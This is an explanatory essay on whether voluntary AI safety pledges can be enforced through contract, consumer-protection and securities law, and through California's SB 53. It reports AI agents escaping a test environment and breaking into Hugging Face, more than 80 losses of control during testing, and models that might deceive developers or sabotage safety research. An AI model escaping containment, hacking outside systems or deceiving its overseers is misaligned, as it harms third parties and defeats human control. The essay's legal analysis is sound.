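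The award was against Texaco, not the Getty side. If a safety pledge is a contract, a customer who knows about it and pays a developer to skip the promised tests could also be liable. No higher court gave a final ruling on the size of the award. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas' *Texaco, Inc. v. Pennzoil Co* (1988) records that the appeal court affirmed the judgment but modified it, and that the parties later agreed to end the case.

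### Honour clauses

Companies can state in an agreement that they do not intend it to be legally enforceable. J. R. Crompton gave Rose & Frank the sole right to sell its carbonised tissue paper in the United States until March 1920. Their document stated that it was not a formal or legal agreement and that no court would have jurisdiction over it, but the companies "honourably" pledged themselves to carry it out. Crompton ended the arrangement early, Rose & Frank sued, and in December 1924 the House of Lords held that the clause was effective.

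The clause overcame the presumption that businesses intend their agreements to be legally binding. According to the case summary *Rose and Frank Co v JR Crompton and Bros Ltd*, a company that breaks such an understanding damages its honour and reputation, but the injured party recovers nothing. The clause did not cover individual orders that Crompton had already accepted, which the Lords treated as ordinary contracts of sale. Similarly, an AI accord could be binding in honour only, while a developer's agreement with an auditor it hired under the accord could be legally enforceable.

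An honour clause may persuade cautious lawyers to let a company promise more, since a mistake will not lead to a lawsuit. Other companies then have to decide whether they prefer the fuller promise to a narrower one they could enforce.

### Relying on a promise when there is no contract

Someone who acted on a promise may have a claim even if they gave nothing in exchange. Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise if the company should have expected people to rely on it, someone did rely on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy to what that person lost by relying on the promise. In England the doctrine can stop a company from going back on a promise not to enforce its existing rights, but it does not ordinarily create a new right to sue.

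Suppose Larch promises Alder that it will delay its next flagship model for 30 days, and Alder delays its own launch in response. Larch then launches immediately, and Alder's delay loses it $2 million a day, or $60 million in total. An American court might award Alder some or all of the $60 million if Larch's promise was clear and Alder's decision to wait was reasonable. An English court would probably reject the claim unless the two companies had a contract. But if Alder owed Larch a monthly fee and Larch had promised to waive it during the delay, Alder could use that promise in England to resist paying for that month.

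Reasonable reliance is the difficult part to prove for safety pledges. A company will struggle to show that it reasonably risked $60 million on a document that is labelled "voluntary" and contains the words "aims to".

### Who could sue, and for what

The table shows the best argument open to each kind of claimant.

| Claimant | Best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A rival that signed the same pledge | The companies exchanged promises, or the rival held back a model in reliance | Each company may only have stated its own policy |
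| A government that convened the pledge | It was a party and gave something in return, such as a purchase | Governments usually offer only publicity |
| A member of the public | The companies made a contract for the public's benefit | There may be no contract, or no sign that the public was meant to enforce it |

American and English law both let some outsiders enforce a contract that the parties made for the outsiders' benefit. An outsider can't enforce a contract just because they would be better off if the parties kept it. For example, everyone near a chemical plant benefits from its maintenance contract, but the plant's owner rarely means to give them all a right to sue over a late inspection.

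Damages are a further problem, because a safety promise mostly reduces the chance of harm. Suppose Larch skips the 90 days of testing it promised, which would have prevented half of all serious accidents. A victim usually has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the loss. The chance that testing would have prevented this particular accident is exactly 50 per cent, so the victim narrowly fails. If no accident happens, the public has run a risk but has no loss that a court can easily price.

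A rival's losses are easier to express in money but hard to trace to the breach. If Larch launches 90 days early, Alder has to separate the customers it lost because of the early launch from those who would have preferred Larch's model anyway. Pennzoil's claim at least involved a definite number of shares at a definite price.

Money is a poor substitute for safety, so a claimant has good reason to ask for a court order instead. But judges want orders to specify exactly what the company must do, and they dislike supervising a business for years. They could more easily forbid Larch to release one model for 90 days than require it to maintain "robust" controls. Even the simpler order would be expensive to seek, because a claimant who wants to stop a release before the trial usually has to give security or promise to cover the company's losses if the claim fails. In the earlier example, those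 losses came to $1.8 billion, which few charities could pay.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have tested whether assurances among founders can bind an AI company, but it ended over a deadline. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning the mission he had paid for and enriching themselves through a commercial business.

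The two main claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Neither is a claim for breach of contract. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust. The founders' assurances still mattered, because the jury would have considered whether the founders broke promises to Musk, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported.

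The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not decide whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that she thought "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

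Musk had three years to sue on the trust claim and two on the unjust enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim could reach back only to August 2021 and the unjust enrichment claim only to August 2022. Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. He had asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

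Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, so the case does not establish that founders' assurances are worthless, nor does it support his account of what the founders promised. He said he would appeal, but the appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described that summer was in a separate dispute, over xAI's trade secrets.

The deadline for suing is a particular problem with safety promises, because companies tend to abandon them gradually. If a claimant waits for unmistakable proof, the time limit may already have started with the first quiet change of policy. Musk also had an advantage over most critics of an AI developer because he had given the organisation money for a stated purpose.

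### The White House Accord as a contract

Of the requirements for a contract, the accord of September 2026 comes closest to meeting acceptance. Representatives of six companies signed a common text, and signing was clearly optional. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is less clear who made an offer to whom. The companies wrote that they "are committed", but the published passages do not identify anyone to whom the companies owe the commitment.

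The case for an exchange is weaker. The companies began from the view that each is responsible for its own technology, and none made its controls conditional on anyone else's, so the commitments read like six similar policies announced together. In the published passages, the government promises nothing in return. The companies did promise to meet regularly to set standards, which comes closer to an exchange because each needs the others to attend.

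The duties are also indefinite. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author was on a team that negotiated security agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, quotes the words that introduce the four layers, "we believe each company should implement". It notes that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should". "Will" appears only in the promise to meet. This criticism gives too little weight to the pact's closing sentence, in which the companies call themselves committed to the controls. But even with a firmer verb, a judge could not tell from the text how robust a control must be or which audit is good enough.

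Most of the evidence suggests that the companies did not intend to make a contract. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that was a remark about the accord, not an honour clause in it. The companies' statement that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws" is better evidence, because it suggests they did not think they had already created legal duties. The title "Joint Commitment" adds little, because a label does not settle what the parties intended.

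Customers don't gain a right to sue just because the companies claim the controls will give them and the public confidence. The dates announced in December make a few of the duties more definite, but they don't create an exchange or show that the companies intended to be bound. An American or English court would therefore very probably find no contract.

### An agreement to report incidents within 72 hours

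Suppose instead that Larch, Alder and a third developer, Rowan, sign a one-page agreement with these terms:

1. If a party's model enters an outside computer system without permission, that party will send the other two a written report within 72 hours after its security team learns of the entry.
2. The report will name the model and describe the fault that allowed the entry.
3. Each party makes this promise in return for the same promise from the other two.
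4. The agreement is legally binding for two years from signature, and New York law governs it.

If the signatories have authority and the exchange of information is lawful under competition law, this is very likely a contract. The three signatures show offer and acceptance among named companies. The third term states the exchange, and the reports have value because rivals can use them to check their own models for the same fault. The duty is small but definite, since a judge can compare when the security team learned of the entry with when the report arrived. The fourth term deals with the intention to be legally bound.

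The remedies are also better. Suppose Larch's security team learns of a break-in at nine o'clock on Monday morning and fails to send its report by the deadline of nine on Thursday. On Saturday, Alder's model uses the same fault to enter a supplier's system, and Alder has to pay the supplier $4 million. If Alder can show that its engineers would have fixed the fault within a day of reading the report, it can link the $4 million loss to Larch's failure to report. If Alder had suffered no incident, it would have won little more than a declaration that Larch broke the agreement. The three companies could avoid that result by agreeing in advance on a payment for each late report, as long as the sum was a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a punishment.

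A court order would come too late for Monday's incident, but a judge could order Larch to report future incidents, because the agreement specifies what a report must contain and when it is due. The supplier would still have trouble suing under the agreement, because the developers promised to inform one another and nothing in the four terms suggests they meant to give outsiders a claim.

Small changes to the wording could defeat or weaken Alder's claim. If the fourth term were an honourable pledge that excluded the courts, Alder would have no contract claim for its $4 million. If the developers had only announced an "agreement in principle" and left their lawyers to define an incident, Alder might first have to persuade a jury that the developers had already made a deal.

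## How regulators, investors and state laws can enforce a voluntary promise

A safety pledge that no court would treat as a contract can still get a company into legal trouble. If the company tells customers or investors that it is keeping the pledge when it isn't, it may have deceived them. A California statute also requires large AI developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and New York has passed a similar one.

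### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the section, set out its test for deception in a policy statement of 1983:

1. The company makes a representation, in words or by its conduct, or leaves out something that customers needed to know.
2. The representation or omission is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
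3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money. Suppose the fictional developer Larch tells hospitals that outsiders test each of its models for 90 days, but gives them only ten. The claim is specific, a hospital can't easily check it, and a hospital that cared about testing might have bought from another developer instead. The FTC would have a good case, even though no contract required Larch to allow 90 days of testing.

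A broken promise is not always deceptive under this test. If Larch sincerely announces in January that it will do 90 days of testing, then changes its mind in June and tells its customers, the January announcement accurately described its plans at the time. The announcement would have been deceptive if Larch had never meant to do the testing or had no basis for thinking it could, and it would become deceptive if Larch dropped the testing but left the claim on its website.

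A deadline can make a vague pledge easier to enforce. The White House Accord has no deadlines, but the six companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the White House's December statement. A company that misses that date has broken a promise, which may have no legal consequence. But if it tells customers the following February that an external auditor is checking its controls when it hasn't hired one, it has made a false statement of fact.

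### The Facebook precedent

The FTC built much of its practice in this area on privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. Facebook also claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" programme, a promise similar to an AI safety pledge, but according to the FTC it did not.

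Facebook settled, and the FTC made the order final in 2012. The order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected users' information, and required independent assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by misleading users about their control over data that apps could get through their friends. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and set up an independent privacy committee of its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally.

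Facebook paid no penalty in 2012 because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act under section 5. It can obtain an order, and a company that breaks the order now faces a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's main way of suing directly to recover customers' money. A developer that misdescribed its safety testing might therefore face only an order the first time, but that order could make its voluntary promise a legal duty for 20 years. Facebook's board committee had much the same form as the one in the White House Accord, but the government could punish Facebook for not having it.

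AI safety promises fit the test less well than privacy promises do, because many of them protect people other than the customer. A Facebook user cares who sees her own photographs, but someone choosing a chatbot may not care whether an unreleased model might break out of a laboratory and attack another company. Polls showing public worry about AI don't prove that customers care about these promises, since people can worry about an industry and still choose the cheapest product. The FTC would have an easier time with promises made to business customers, who often ask suppliers about security before they buy.

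If materiality is hard to prove, the FTC can argue that the conduct was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. An unfairness claim doesn't require a promise, so it may suit an attack on an outside company better than a deception claim does.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

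On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the White House Accord, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC had sent both companies civil subpoenas by 15 October.

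The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency wants marketing materials and records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and it intends to question senior executives under oath. The marketing materials are the most relevant to voluntary promises, because the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with their own incident records. The newsletter AI Central reported that the FTC also planned demands to METR, a nonprofit that had examined several of the incidents.

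The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if AI agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests then hack someone. But according to AI Central, he has also described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. He may therefore be more interested in the break-ins than in whether the companies kept their joint pledges. In mid-November, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) still described the FTC's work as an investigation and noted that such investigations can take years.

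### California's lawsuit and other state cases

State attorneys general have moved faster. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes his two claims. One relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

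The deception part of the case depends on OpenAI's assurances. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of the escape after assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and with constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI did give those assurances, a court could compare them with the company's logs without deciding how safe an AI laboratory should be.

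OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The reply is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it is a weaker answer to the deception claim, because OpenAI's assurances about the problem could be false even if every developer shares it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

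Bonta has asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the size of any penalty will depend on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. If each misleading message to the public counted, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of individual marketing communications.

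Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the exchange of documents before trial could also help by producing a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before much of that became public.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI under the same competition law in September. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), the group argues that the break-in was an unlawful business practice because it violated California's anti-hacking statute. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

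The group faces two obstacles that the attorney general mostly avoids. First, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, and the group says that, as far as it knows, it wasn't hacked. It could argue that it still qualifies, because California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice. Second, the anti-hacking statute covers intentional access, and OpenAI can say that no person there intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

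Iowa, Kansas and six other states each sued OpenAI in their own courts in October, alleging that it misled people about the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Florida had sued in June, with four of its ten counts alleging deceptive or unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Most of these claims concern what the chatbot tells its users and have little to do with joint pledges, but they show that attorneys general from both parties will treat a developer's safety statements as ordinary marketing claims.

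An attorney general can also bargain with a company for a promise. Bonta was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's change of corporate structure in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI wanted clearance that only the state could give, so the agreement involved an exchange, which the White House Accord appears to lack.

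### Misleading investors

Federal securities law prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. Under the general rule, Rule 10b-5, an investor must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused a loss. The rule covers private share sales as well as stock exchange trading, so it already applied to developers when they raised money privately.

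Judges distinguish statements that an investor could rely on from vague optimism, which they call puffery. "We care deeply about safety" is usually puffery, while "Outside testers had 90 days with this model" can be proved false. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer for describing its efforts to comply with regulations while its compliance was failing. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because the descriptions were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

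However, circumstances can make a general assurance misleading. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the company said publicly that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, alleged that Boeing already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem and was redesigning it. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. By the same reasoning, an AI company's claim that "our models are safe" may ordinarily be puffery but become misleading if the company makes it just after its engineers discover that a model has escaped.

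A stock-market listing makes such statements riskier. To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought those shares can sue the company over a material falsehood in the document without proving intent to mislead. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them reason to ask for proof of each safety claim. A legal protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings does not cover a company's first public offering.

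Suppose Larch sells 100 million shares at $100 each and states in its registration document that no model leaves the company without 90 days of outside testing. A newspaper then reveals that Larch's last two models had ten days, and the shares fall to $92. If the investors still hold all the shares, they could claim up to $800 million, minus any part of the fall that Larch can trace to other causes. That is far more than a typical consumer penalty, but the money goes to investors, not to the people the tests would have protected. If the shares rose because investors liked faster releases, there would be no loss to recover, however dangerous the releases were.

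Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have held its planned share offering yet. In October, The Free Press Journal still described OpenAI as preparing to list its shares.

A registration document may also reveal how firm a promise is. Lawyers usually want the company to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, so a developer that has signed an accord may state that it can change its safety policies at any time. That warning would make it harder for investors to claim that the company misled them. Warnings must also be honest. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to pursue a claim against Google's parent company for presenting a privacy failure as a future risk when it had already found one. A developer might face the same claim if it warned that its models "could" escape after several had already done so.

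### What California's SB 53 requires

Consumer and securities law punish a company for misleading people, but they don't usually require it to have or follow a safety plan. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires both. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

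Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

1. *Publish.* The developer must put a safety framework on its website. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists the required contents, which include the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes against that risk, its use of outside assessors and its handling of models that it uses only internally. The law prescribes the topics but mostly leaves the answers to the company.

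2. *Follow.* The developer must implement the framework and comply with it. It can change its mind, but it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days. If Larch cut its testing period from 90 days to ten on 1 March and released a model on 2 March, the public might not learn of the change until the end of the month.

3. *Make no false statement.* The developer must not mislead people about whether it is following the framework. The statute also covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

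4. *Pay for a breach.* The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to failing to publish the required documents, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue if the company retaliates. This matters because the evidence that a developer skipped a promised test is usually inside the company.

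A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that these duties cover, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic. But the attorney general can act before anyone gets hurt. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Under SB 53, a company that skips a test it promised in its framework commits a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless.

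The definition of a reportable incident may not clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody. According to National Law Review's summary, the definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's safety controls. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for models that could bypass a third party's security and expose confidential data, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported.

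### The allegations that OpenAI broke its own framework

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI stated in the accompanying safety report that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the document in which it ranks dangers and promises safeguards. It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

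The framework requires extra safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that they apply only if a model can also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that its tests had not found this ability in the model. It told a reporter that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

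OpenAI weakened its defence by conceding that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. It also explained its reading in the safety report issued with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand. But if the safeguards did depend on autonomy, the Midas Project would need evidence that the model had it, and an earlier model's strong scores are only indirect evidence. The dispute shows how much a company gains by writing the text it will later interpret. SB 53's good-faith exemption could protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not a failure to comply.

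The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. When California sued OpenAI nine months later, it reportedly based its claims on the competition law and public nuisance, not on a separate breach of SB 53.

After the Hugging Face break-in, critics made the more serious allegation that OpenAI's models had reached the framework's "Critical" level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it. But he noted that the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have demonstrated. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

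Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. That was true when OpenAI first wrote it, but it has been doubtful since January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish to comply with the law. A company could keep its voluntary framework outside this requirement by publishing a different document for SB 53. In February, however, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework without arguing that California couldn't enforce the framework.

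### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the act, like SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty could deter a company that is willing to pay the first.

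Illinois's SB 315 is also relevant, but its name doesn't show whether it has become law, because a measure can keep the label "SB" (Senate bill) after it is enacted. For any state measure, the points to check are whether it is in force, whether a developer must follow its own framework as well as publish it, how freely the developer can change the framework, and who can sue.

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the Trump administration has tried to use that power against state AI rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. According to Gallagher, it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in return. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general had already opposed a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission might override state AI laws (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into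 State AI Preemption*, 2025).

These efforts do not seem to have displaced SB 53. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it would have had little reason to do if the law had stopped applying. In October the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) still described the administration's efforts as attempts. Neither a White House recommendation nor an executive order can repeal a state statute. If Congress did override state AI laws, general consumer protection law might well survive, depending on the wording.

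The table applies all three bodies of law to statements that Larch might make about its tests for catastrophic risks.

| What Larch states or does | Customers, under section 5 | Investors, after a listing | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Usually too vague to mislead | Usually puffery | Little to enforce |
| "We aim to give testers 90 days", when it has never tried | Possibly deceptive, because it implies a real effort | Possibly misleading | Possibly a false statement |
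| "Testers had 90 days with this model", when they had ten | Deceptive if it affects what customers buy | A false statement, with damages if the shares fall | A false statement |
| Promises 90 days for every model, then releases one after ten | Deceptive if Larch never meant it or kept advertising it | Misleading if Larch knew that its plans had changed | A breach if the promise is in its framework |

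### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

A developer that may have to pay for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose Larch can promise either 90 or 60 days of testing, and expects the longer promise to win it $6 million of extra business and the shorter one $5 million. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the 90-day promise and a 1 per cent chance of breaking the 60-day one. If a breach costs nothing, Larch promises 90 days. If a breach costs $20 million, the longer promise is worth $4 million on average and the shorter one $4.8 million, so Larch promises 60.

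The public may still be better off with the smaller promise. If Larch could break a 90-day promise freely, it might cut testing to 30 days whenever Alder was about to launch. A 60-day promise that it nearly always kept would then protect people better. The size of the penalty also matters. If a breach cost only $1 million, as under SB 53, the 90-day promise would be worth $5.9 million and the 60-day promise $4.99 million, so Larch would still promise 90 days. Critics who call the penalty trivial therefore can't easily argue that it makes companies promise much less, unless companies mainly fear the accompanying investigation and bad publicity.

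The best evidence that companies promise less when their promises can be enforced comes from Anthropic. It already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes the framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so its choice suggests that even a company that favours the law may want to limit what the state can enforce. But the Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its fuller policy easy to revise as it learned more.

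But companies can also weaken promises that the law doesn't enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary policy's core commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 is a poor explanation for that change if the policy lay outside the framework that the law enforces. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competition, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

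OpenAI had opposed California's safety legislation, but it asked for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, when it had a damaged reputation to repair. A rule that also binds rivals puts a company at less of a disadvantage than a promise it makes alone. AI Central argues that large laboratories gain from such rules because smaller competitors would have to build the compliance teams that the large ones already have. The request is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will accept common rules than that it will make bolder promises of its own.

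Laws also differ in how much they encourage developers to say less. Under section 5, a developer can avoid most of the risk by making no safety claims at all. SB 53 removes that option by requiring developers to publish a framework on the listed topics, though the framework can still be vague. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that this flexibility may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to leaving them to the companies that have to meet them. Privacy law gives her objection some support. California has required commercial websites to post privacy policies since 2004, and many of those policies give the company broad permission to use data.

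The law still partly covers detailed promises that a developer moves into a second document. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without asking California, but it would risk a penalty if it falsely claimed to have run a safety test under that policy.

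## Checking how earlier pledges were kept

Outsiders can judge a new pledge partly by how well the same companies kept their old ones. That record is hard to assess because most published scores measure what companies disclose. A company can keep a promise and never mention it, or publish a web page about a promise it keeps badly. A score also can't show what the company would have done without the pledge.

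### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that joined the White House's 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year late. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gave one point for each yes. They accepted as evidence only documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blamed much of the disagreement, which was high for yes-or-no questions, on the vague wording of the commitments.

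Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent.

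Anthropic's score of 80 per cent shows how the points add up.

| Commitment | Points | What decided the score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Internal and outside testers, covering the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | Membership of industry bodies, and model access for the US AI Safety Institute |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | No document stated that only staff who need the weights can reach them |
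| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | A bounty programme that covers AI systems |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Awarded by default, because its models don't produce audio or images |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Published reports on its Claude models |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | No evidence found on privacy or on empowering its trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | No qualifying programme found |
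| Total | 24 of 30 | 80 per cent |

Without the four default points, Anthropic would score 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent, almost the same as Google. Removing the defaults affects lower-scoring companies more, with Cohere falling from 43 to 35 per cent. The defaults also explain why watermarking has the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92 per cent, although the companies that make audio or images still averaged 84 per cent.

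The weighting also affects the result. Every question counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for stating what a model should not be used for as for running a programme against insider theft. Seven of the 30 points are for public reporting and only two are for rewarding people who report flaws, which favours companies that publish a lot.

The scores can be too low or too high. A company with excellent security may score poorly because it keeps the details private, since publishing them could help a thief. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a zero on another commitment doesn't prove a breach. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so an early signatory with weaker models could score badly without having broken a promise. Wang and colleagues were also lenient,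 giving Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

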